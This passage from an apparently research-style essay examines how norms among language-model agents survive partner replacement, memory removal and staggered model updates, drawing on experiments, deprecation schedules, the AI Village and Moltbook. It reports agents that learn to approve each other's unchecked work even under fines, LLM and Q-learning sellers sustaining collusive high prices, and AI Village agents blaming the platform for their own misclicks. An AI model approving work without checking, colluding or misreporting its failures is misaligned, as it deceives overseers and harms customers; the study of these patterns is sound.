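How often the practice returned depended largely on the newcomer's model. When the remaining agent was GPT-6-Luna, the practice returned twice as often with a DeepSeek newcomer as with a Gemini one. When the remaining agent was Gemini, it returned about twice as often with a DeepSeek newcomer as with a GPT-6-Luna one. DeepSeek newcomers accepted at almost exactly the same rate as DeepSeek agents in fresh pairs, which suggests that they learned from the reward and would have done so with any partner. Gemini newcomers paired with a DeepSeek agent accepted 68% of the time instead of 44%, which is the best evidence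 of learning from a partner.

The remaining agent's model also mattered. GPT-6-Luna newcomers re-formed the practice in 14 of 15 runs when the remaining agent used DeepSeek, but in only 7 of 15 when it used Gemini. A newcomer could also weaken the practice in the agent that already had it. Remaining GPT-6-Luna agents accepted 75% of the time when the newcomer used the same model, but only 36% of the time when it used Gemini.

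Small differences in the table mean little. Each mix of models appears twice in the fresh-pairs column, and GPT-6-Luna with DeepSeek formed the practice in 5 of 15 runs in one entry and 9 of 15 in the other. In history-by-history comparisons, only the two pairings of DeepSeek with Gemini fully re-formed the practice clearly faster than fresh pairs formed it.

Every cross-model replacement took place while the reward was in effect. Without the reward, a newcomer on another model would probably also reject, since fresh agents on all three models did. It is harder to predict whether the remaining agent would keep up the practice when paired with a newcomer that behaves differently from copies of itself.

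### What kept the practice going

Cahyono also removed parts of both agents' memories when the reward stopped, without replacing either agent. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Removed from memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
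| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wiping all memory ended the practice on all three models, but removing one part of memory ended it in only one of nine cases. Clearing only the chat logs could therefore end the practice with one model but have no effect with another. For Gemini, the result also depended on how the practice began. After losing their messages, pairs that had explicitly agreed to accept each other's work still accepted it in 96% of episodes, compared with 22% for the other pairs, presumably because the agreement had left traces elsewhere in memory.

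A norm that a group maintains for itself should last after every member has forgotten the original record. Cahyono tested this in a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, in which each agent remembered only its last five episodes. Both agents accepted in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next five. Pairs with full memories stayed at 72% throughout. The pairs' continued use of the practice was not enough to sustain it without the memory of being rewarded.

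Other evidence also suggests that much of an agent's behaviour depends on its memory. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) studied a social world of 50 agents with different personas. Across 20 pairs of agents, giving one agent the other's accumulated memory moved its behaviour about 60% of the way towards the other's. Swapping the written personas had a slightly smaller effect.

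The agents in Cahyono's game had dropped the rule because they could not follow it, and the most effective remedy was to make it possible to follow. The software told agents that complete logs now fitted in a message, and it planted faulty work in one agent's task. The other agent accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases on GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 on DeepSeek and 2 of 45 on Gemini, almost the same as agents with no memory of the practice. Under an unexplained fine of 10 points for each improper acceptance, both agents still accepted work improperly in 66%, 100% and 98% of episodes, respectively.

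These results come from one game and from pairs that formed the practice within ten episodes, so they may overstate how firmly a typical pair would hold to it. A pilot on database questions, with five GPT-6-Luna histories, gave a similar but weaker result. In that pilot, without the reward, the remaining agent accepted in 25 of 50 verdicts and the newcomer in none. With the reward, the practice re-formed in only 3 of 10 runs. The agents kept full transcripts, and an agent that keeps only notes might forget the practice sooner.

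### Why Q-learning agents fail with a new partner

Economists had already tested partner replacement with Q-learning agents, which are much simpler than language-model agents. A Q-learning agent keeps a table estimating how profitable each action will be in each situation and updates it as it plays. Two such agents selling competing products often learn to charge high prices without communicating. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that these prices collapse when each agent meets a rival from a different training run.

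Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, confirmed this with 1,024 trained pairs. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, agents that had trained together averaged 0.669. After the experimenters stopped all learning and matched agents from different pairs, the average fell to 0.134. It fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

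This happens because most of each agent's table contains little more than early guesses. The table covers 225 situations, since each agent chooses among 15 prices based on both sellers' previous prices (15 × 15). As training goes on, the agents explore less and keep returning to a few of these situations. A stranger responds differently and soon leads the agent into a situation it has hardly ever seen. The agent's choice there is close to arbitrary, which pushes the stranger into unfamiliar situations too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the two agents sustain the high price only as a pair.

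Eschenbaum and colleagues tested this explanation by letting each agent see only its own last price. The agents then had too little information to fit their behaviour closely to one rival, and the high prices that they did learn survived a change of partner. Agents can also regain some of the lost profit by continuing to learn after rematching. In an earlier experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the agents' extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the possible gain after rematching, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

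A language-model agent can apply what it has learned more widely than a Q-learning agent can. A sentence in its memory such as "A summary is good enough" applies to any partner, while an entry in a Q-learning table applies only to one exact pair of prices. But the contrast also reflects the two games, because a high price is profitable only if the rival keeps its price high too, while accepting a summary requires nothing of the partner.

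Cahyono tried a fairer comparison by replacing a language-model agent in a pricing game. The test used GPT-6-Luna in three markets where both firms had settled on high prices. Both firms stayed in the high-price range in all 30 later periods when nobody was replaced, but in only 9 of 30 after a newcomer replaced one of them. The test was inconclusive because newcomers opened above the monopoly price, so the agreement broke down without restoring competition. Still, it suggests that an agreement between language-model agents may not survive a newcomer when it depends on both sides.

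The newcomer also has to be able to respond to the other agents' signals. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a 2026 paper on pricing agents, a language-model seller tried to establish high prices with a Q-learning agent that had trained against another Q-learner, but the Q-learning agent did not respond to its signals. Two language-model sellers playing each other reached lasting high prices after an average of 195 rounds.

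### Practices written down outside the participants

If a group keeps a shared record, a newcomer can learn its norms from that record instead of from other members. Unlike Cahyono's newcomers, the memoryless agents that edited public wikis in 2026 had shared pages to read. They are an extreme case because the whole population turned over within hours, yet De Marzo and colleagues found that newcomers still took up the existing style, even in the usernames they invented. Among 1,201 usernames, only 6% of the parts, such as "Scout" or "Helper", had never appeared in an earlier name. When the page in front of a newcomer favoured one wording and recent edits elsewhere favoured another, the newcomer followed the page 72% of the time.

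Written rules can also help a completely new team. In Du, Zhang and colleagues' *Relic* (2026), teams of coding agents make rules in response to repeated problems, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface. New agents with no memory then build a different product. Their software passed 25.4% of the tests with no inherited rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when the system also built the rules into how it assigned and checked work.

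The scores measure how well the software worked, so they show that the rules were useful but not how faithfully the newcomers followed them. A rule that the system enforces needs less support from the members. It may survive any number of replacements, but it is closer to what Anagnou and Salge call scaffolding than to a norm.

### Turnover across generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied replacement over ten generations. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives away part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so an agent could gain from generosity only through its reputation. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents stayed and six newcomers replaced the rest. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies.

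Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations per model, never mixing models within a population. Cooperation rose substantially in three of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations. Those three began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the other two began at 44% and 47%. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and cooperation fell slightly in all five GPT-4o populations. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that the same replacement system can increase cooperation with one model and reduce it with another.

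Two processes could produce these trends. Generous agents may do better under the norm, so they survive and pass on their strategies. Or newcomers may shift the strategies they read towards their model's bias, as people in the dark room moved each estimate towards 4 inches. Claude newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and GPT-4o newcomers less so. Vallinder and Hughes could not separate the two processes because every generation involved both.

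*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by adding a condition without selection. Each market had 20 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts. Agents left when they ran out of money, and a model created their replacements by rewriting the prompts of the most profitable agents. In the condition without selection, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and the new prompts came from randomly chosen agents. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

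| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% |
| Long answers cost money | 37% | 10% |
| No selection | 38% | 67% |

The 29-point rise without selection was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that rewriting alone improves the prompts. If it does, it could account for about half of the 57-point rise in the market that punished wrong answers. It cannot explain the fall in the market that charged for long answers, where selection had the opposite effect. The agents never interacted with one another, so these changes were not norms. A study of norms could use the same comparison by replacing the least successful members in some groups and random members in others.

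Turnover can also make a group more uniform without any agent learning the group's norm. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) tracked the language of online communities of AI agents for 18 weeks. In some communities the members' writing became more alike, but the agents that stayed throughout did not become more similar to one another. The more likely cause was a change in which agents were active. A group that keeps its practice through many replacements may likewise be attracting newcomers that already behave that way, so an experimenter needs to record how each newcomer behaves before it meets the group.

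## What uncoordinated model updates do to shared norms

Experiments on swaps and newcomers usually change one agent, at a moment the experimenter picks. In deployment, providers update their models at different times, so a group that uses models from several providers may have some agents on new models and others on old ones much of the time. How much this harms a cooperative norm depends partly on how differently successive versions behave.

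### Cooperation from one version to the next

Affonso's sixteen cheaper models all faced the same games and opponents, so their cooperation rates are comparable across versions.

| Product line | Earliest version tested | Next version tested | Latest version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini size | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano size | GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1% | – | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
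| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

Affonso's headline figure for OpenAI is a 33-fold fall in cooperation, from 50.3% to 1.5%, but it compares a Mini with a Nano, so the models differ in size as well as generation. Among the Minis alone, the fall is eightfold. Affonso also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. That figure is wrong, because defection nearly doubles, from 49.7% to 93.7% of choices. This is still a drastic change for the agents dealing with the model.

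GPT-5.4, a larger model, cooperated 48.4% of the time, which Affonso describes as a partial recovery. But it played only scripted opponents, once per combination, so its rate is not comparable with the Minis'. Anthropic's four frontier models, tested in the same limited way, all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. Evidently, a new version can raise cooperation, lower it or leave it about the same.

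Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) concluded that a model's provider matters more than its generation. Each of four models wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned them into code. Twelve simulated agents played these strategies under a Moran process, in which copies of successful agents replace randomly chosen ones until all twelve share one attitude. Each condition had 500 runs. The figures for the two older models come from an earlier study by Willis and colleagues that used the same protocol. The table gives the share of runs with the standard prompt and no random errors that ended with every agent aggressive.

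| Model | Four agents of each attitude at the start | Eight of twelve aggressive at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% |

Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises that the two Claude models are nearly identical, but this is true only of the first column. When aggressive agents start in the majority, they prevail three times as often with the older Claude as with the newer one.

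The claim that differences between providers exceed any change within a lineage is also doubtful. It rests on comparing Gemini's worst result with GPT-5.4 Mini's best, which come from different prompts and starting conditions. Under matching conditions, the largest gap in aggressive outcomes between current models is 34 percentage points, while the change from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Mini is 44 points. For cooperative outcomes, the gap between current models is 31 points, which is larger than the 23-point change from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Mini. The two Google models also differ significantly from each other, so a model's provider is a poor predictor of how that provider's next model will behave.

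GPT-5.4 Mini came out as the most cooperative of Zúñiga Bolívar's four models, while Affonso's GPT-5 Mini almost always defected, but the two experiments measured different things. Zúñiga Bolívar told each model which attitude to write for, so the results show which strategies win and give little evidence of which the model would choose. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated in under 3% of rounds and died out because they earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones.

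Researchers have tested later models in other games. For example, Sinishaw and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in self-play. Those games and prompts differ from Affonso's, so the results do not extend his series. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a larger simulation by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents, in which newer models made outcomes worse.

### A staggered update, worked through

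Suppose there are very many warehouse agents, and all of them lend each other truck space. A provider then moves a share *p* of them to a model that always refuses. If agents meet at random, and unchanged agents stop lending to partners that refuse, lending continues only where both agents are unchanged. Each agent in a random pair is unchanged with probability 1 − *p*, so mutual lending falls to

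(1 − *p*)²

of its former level. That is 81% if a tenth of the agents change and 49% if three tenths do. The loss is slightly larger in a small group, because an agent cannot meet itself. With one of five agents updated, six of the ten pairs still lend, or 60%, where the formula gives 64%.

The next table compares this case with two others.

| Share updated | New agents always refuse | Each version lends only to its own | New agents refuse, but lenders find each other |
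|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 82% | 90% |
| 30% | 49% | 58% | 70% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 9% | 58% | 30% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the third column, the new model is as cooperative as the old one, but the two misread each other. Mutual lending then falls to (1 − *p*)² + *p*², which is lowest halfway through the update and recovers as the rest of the agents change. The same formula applies to a convention if the old model stamps M and the new one stamps Q. In such cases the loss comes from mixing the models, so a fast update does less harm than a slow one. Mixed pairs need not fail, though. An update between models that cooperate as fully as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's three larger ones did when answering directly would not reduce mutual lending.

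The last column does not assume that agents meet at random. If lenders can recognise and choose one another, the loss is only the share of agents that changed. Agents that deal mainly with their own company's agents come close to this case when the company updates all of them together. Unequal activity can increase the loss. If busy dispatchers make up 10% of the agents but take 30% of the places in meetings, updating them does as much harm as updating 30% of ordinary agents.

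Real models rarely defect every time, and we can estimate how much that matters from Affonso's figures. GPT-4o Mini cooperates 67.2% of the time after its partner cooperates and 18.3% after its partner defects. For GPT-5 Mini the rates are 10.5% and 2.8%. If each agent responds only to its partner's last move, then in the long run two GPT-4o Mini agents both cooperate in 12.8% of rounds, a mixed pair in 0.9% and two GPT-5 Mini agents in 0.1%. Updating a tenth of the population from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would leave mutual cooperation at 82% of its former level, and updating three tenths would leave it at 52%. The simple formula gives 81% and 49%, so its assumption that cooperation collapses in mixed pairs is nearly right for this update. As before, estimates from Affonso's pooled rates are rough.

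The simple formula also limits the damage to pairs that include an updated agent, which requires agents to remember who refused them. If each unchanged agent instead copies its last partner, whoever that was, and a tenth of the agents always refuse, the share of unchanged agents still willing to lend shrinks by a tenth at every meeting. After five meetings, that share is 59%, and mutual lending across the population is down to 28%. After ten meetings, mutual lending is about 10%. Nobody has tested which of these patterns a group of language-model agents would follow, since Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied defection only within pairs.

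Updated agents may also keep some of the old practice, as Choi and colleagues' work on inherited histories suggests. If half of the updated 30% kept lending because their records showed lending, the loss would be the same as from a 15% update, which leaves 72%.

The same arithmetic applies to an update towards cooperation. If nobody lends at first and a share *p* of agents moves to a model that lends only to partners that lend back, mutual lending reaches just *p*² of its possible level, or 9% when 30% of agents have been updated. An operator who upgrades early to a more cooperative model may therefore see little benefit and wrongly conclude that the new model is no better.

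### How a new model reaches an agent

Providers retire fixed versions with different amounts of notice. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster change. But its schedule shows three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, which both stop on January 14, 2027.

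OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both. An operator still on GPT-4o mini would therefore skip GPT-5 Mini, so Affonso's measurements do not show how that operator's agents will behave after the switch.

Google says stable Gemini versions "usually don't change". It gives two weeks' notice by email before moving a name such as gemini-flash-latest to a new release, which can be a preview or experimental model.

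Even naming a specific version may not keep an agent on the same model. Databricks, a data platform that resells access to models, redirects calls for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from November 19, 2026. An agent set to use the older version would change models without any edit to its settings.

Agents that start on the same model can end up on different ones. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 from its own service on June 15, 2026, and recommends Sonnet 5.5 instead. Databricks set its own retirement date for the model, October 9, and recommends Sonnet 4.6. Two operators who follow the same provider's advice a few months apart can also end up with agents on different models. A table quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5, but by mid-November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol.

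Nor does "running on Claude" identify a model. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active Claude models.

Automatic routing can change which model answers a single request. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers, smaller systems that detect dangerous requests. If they block a request during an agent's work, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. If a partner judges the agent by its last move, that move may have come from a different model than the one the partner meets next.

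Providers change parts of the harness too. OpenAI scheduled the end of its stored, reusable prompts for November 30, 2026, so developers had to move that text into their own code. Anthropic's newer models reject any non-default temperature, so an operator who had lowered it to make an agent more predictable cannot keep that setting after switching to one of them. For some deployed agents, it may be impossible to change only the model, as Choi and colleagues did in their experiment.

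### A replacement without notice

In June 2026, two models became unavailable without notice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the sequence of events. The company released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, while Mythos 5 returned for a limited set of organisations.

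Neither account describes groups of agents, so the episode is not evidence about their norms. The models had been public for only three days, so groups had little time to build practices around them. The episode does show that notice periods do not cover every case. An operator who adopted Fable 5 on its first day and returned to it on July 1 would have changed models three times in just over three weeks. Any notes the agent wrote in that period would come from at least two models.

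Fable 5 had also changed when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks harmless requests more often in routine coding and sends them to Opus 4.8.

Going back to an older model can also leave an agent unable to read part of its record. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lets only the same model or a newer one read its stored reasoning, and drops that reasoning if an operator passes it to an earlier model. When Choi and colleagues removed the old model's reasoning from a shopping history, far fewer habits carried over. A rollback might therefore preserve less of the replaced model's behaviour than an upgrade does, although nobody has tested this with Claude.

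### Records from groups that kept running

The AI Village has run every weekday since April 1, 2025. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent writes its own memory and that a new model joins as a new agent. Its record therefore covers agents joining and leaving, but not an existing agent switching to a different model. Agents rarely leave, though some have had to when a provider shut down their model.

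Turnover was fast at the start. Three of the four original agents had left by April 24, 2025, according to a timeline kept by AI Digest, the charity behind the project. GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o, o3 replaced o1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived as Claude 3.5 Sonnet left.

In the timeline, the agents' habit of blaming the platform for what were probably their own misclicks seems to have outlasted several changes of membership. They did this repeatedly in July and August 2025. In September, when they should have been holding debates, they documented supposed bugs, 48% of which proved impossible to reproduce. They were still blaming the platform in October. By then Claude Opus 4 had left, and Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had joined.

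Newcomers may have learned from older members to blame the software when a click fails, but there are simpler explanations. All the models may do this without being taught, or the interface may have been confusing enough to mislead anyone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were also present throughout, so the habit could have persisted in them alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the weekly summaries that describe the habit, which come with a warning that they may contain errors.

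AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* gives a more direct anecdote from 2026. Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, joined a fundraising project in its last days. It achieved little "except possibly picking up every bad habit in the group", such as flooding message boards for AI agents and then waiting. No one has reported how Kimi behaves in the same project without the other agents, so it may already have had these habits when it joined.

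The Village's transcripts could support a better study. AI Digest has opened more than a year of them to researchers, and Binksmith suggests investigating changes in cooperativeness over time. But the agents usually get a new goal each week, and some goals are competitive, so cooperation could change for that reason alone. The organisers also usually put the most capable model from each leading developer in one chat room and the rest in another, so a new flagship may displace its predecessor to the other room and have fewer chances to learn from it.

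*Agents in the Wild* followed 27,269 agents for nine days on Moltbook, a Reddit-like network on which only AI agents post. Within three to five days, the agents had produced forms of governance, trade and organised religion, but the paper describes their interaction as "structurally hollow". The Decoder reports a similar result from another study of the site. Votes and comments had no detectable effect on what an agent wrote next, and agents that commented on a post did not write more like it afterwards. The researchers attributed changes in an agent's writing to its model or initial prompt.

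If that is right, much of what looks like culture on Moltbook comes from the agents' weights and prompts, and would change as soon as the models did. This is difficult to check because one widely used archive of the site does not record which model each agent runs on. Researchers can avoid the problem by deploying their own agents, as *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* did with thirteen.

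Moltbook has also produced at least one account of an actual model swap. Rude Vulture describes an agent called Pith whose model changed from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.5 while its memories stayed intact. Pith compared the change to "waking up in a different body" and called the new model more literal. This self-report is weak evidence about conduct, because the agents in Kang and colleagues' experiment all professed the same principles and still behaved somewhat differently under pressure.

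### Fixed versions and advance notice

Keeping agents on a fixed model version prevents an operator's own agents from changing unexpectedly, but their partners can still change. It also only postpones the operator's own update. The operator forgoes improvements in the meantime, and the eventual update may span several model generations, as it will for operators still using GPT-4o mini.

Several operators could agree to switch models on the same day. By the earlier calculation, this helps when the versions misread each other, because it shortens the time that both are in use. It is the worst choice when the new model refuses to cooperate, because no unchanged agents would be left to lend to each other and mutual lending would fall to zero at once. The operators would also have to agree on a replacement model, and those that buy through different platforms may not control the date or the model.

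Advance notice of an update gives companies time to prepare, but providers send it to their own customers. If agent C's provider announces an update, the company that runs agent B won't hear about it unless C's operator passes the news on. Contracts between the companies could require that. Telling the agents themselves is riskier, because *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* suggests that the news could reduce cooperation. The news might also have no effect, as when Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna agents about a new partner.

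### Testing the new model in the group

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost. Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before the old model's retirement date. Such tests can catch a model that fails at its job, but a model that stamps Q or refuses to lend may pass them all. To detect a change in a norm, an operator has to have the new model interact with agents that still run on other models, starting from the memories it will inherit.

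Testing how model updates affect norms takes many runs. If three providers each have three versions in use, there are 45 possible pairings, counting each model with itself. Detecting a fall in cooperation from 90% to 80% by the usual statistical standards takes about 200 independent groups on each of the old and new models. Repeated meetings within one group don't count as independent, because they share a history. The tests also have to finish before the old model becomes unavailable. Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative studies as a downside of retiring them.

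Updating a few live agents first takes fewer resources than updating the whole group, but the result can be misleading because unchanged partners may hold the updated agents to a convention that a fully updated group would abandon. An operator who expects to eventually update every agent needs to test both a partial update and a full one.

### Written rules

*The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a software project that used five combinations of model and tool in three weeks. One written rule required a permit and a proof of testing with every code change. Given similar tasks, OpenAI's Codex 5.3 included both in its first submission. Composer 2 submitted only the feature, then added the permit and proof after an automated check rejected the submission. Its slowest change took 23 submissions, one of them for the feature. Both models had the same instructions, so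 the rule survived the change of model only because software enforced it.

Meiklejohn eventually removed that check. In its last hundred runs it had caught nothing that ordinary tests would have missed, and it slowed down every change. He kept narrower rules that each refer to a particular past accident and slow an agent down only when it is about to repeat that accident. One example is a ban on database triggers, which he kept because a trigger had corrupted the dates on many records.

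The text of those rules has stayed in the project through every later configuration, but Meiklejohn does not count how often each model obeyed them. He has argued elsewhere that writing a rule down usually fails to change a model's behaviour. His agents also had no group that could maintain the rules.

A warehouse group can easily write down a rule like "stamp M", and software can easily check it. A rule about when to forgive a partner that refused to lend is harder to state, and a rigid version could be worse than the practice it replaces. A rule can also stop fitting the circumstances, as the catch limit did when the lake was depleted in Curvo and colleagues' study.

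### Choosing what the new model inherits

An operator can also decide which memories to pass on. For the warehouse group, a fixed field can store the letter on a stamp, but reciprocal lending needs individual records of who lent to whom. Full records take a lot of storage and processing, and they include the old model's incidental habits.

Keeping memory intact preserves harmful practices as well as useful ones, such as the approval of unchecked work in Cahyono's game. Wiping every memory ended that practice, but doing the same to the warehouse agents would erase both their letter and their knowledge of which partners lend. Cahyono's other remedy was to make the original rule possible to follow. This erased nothing, but someone had to find out why the agents had been breaking the rule.
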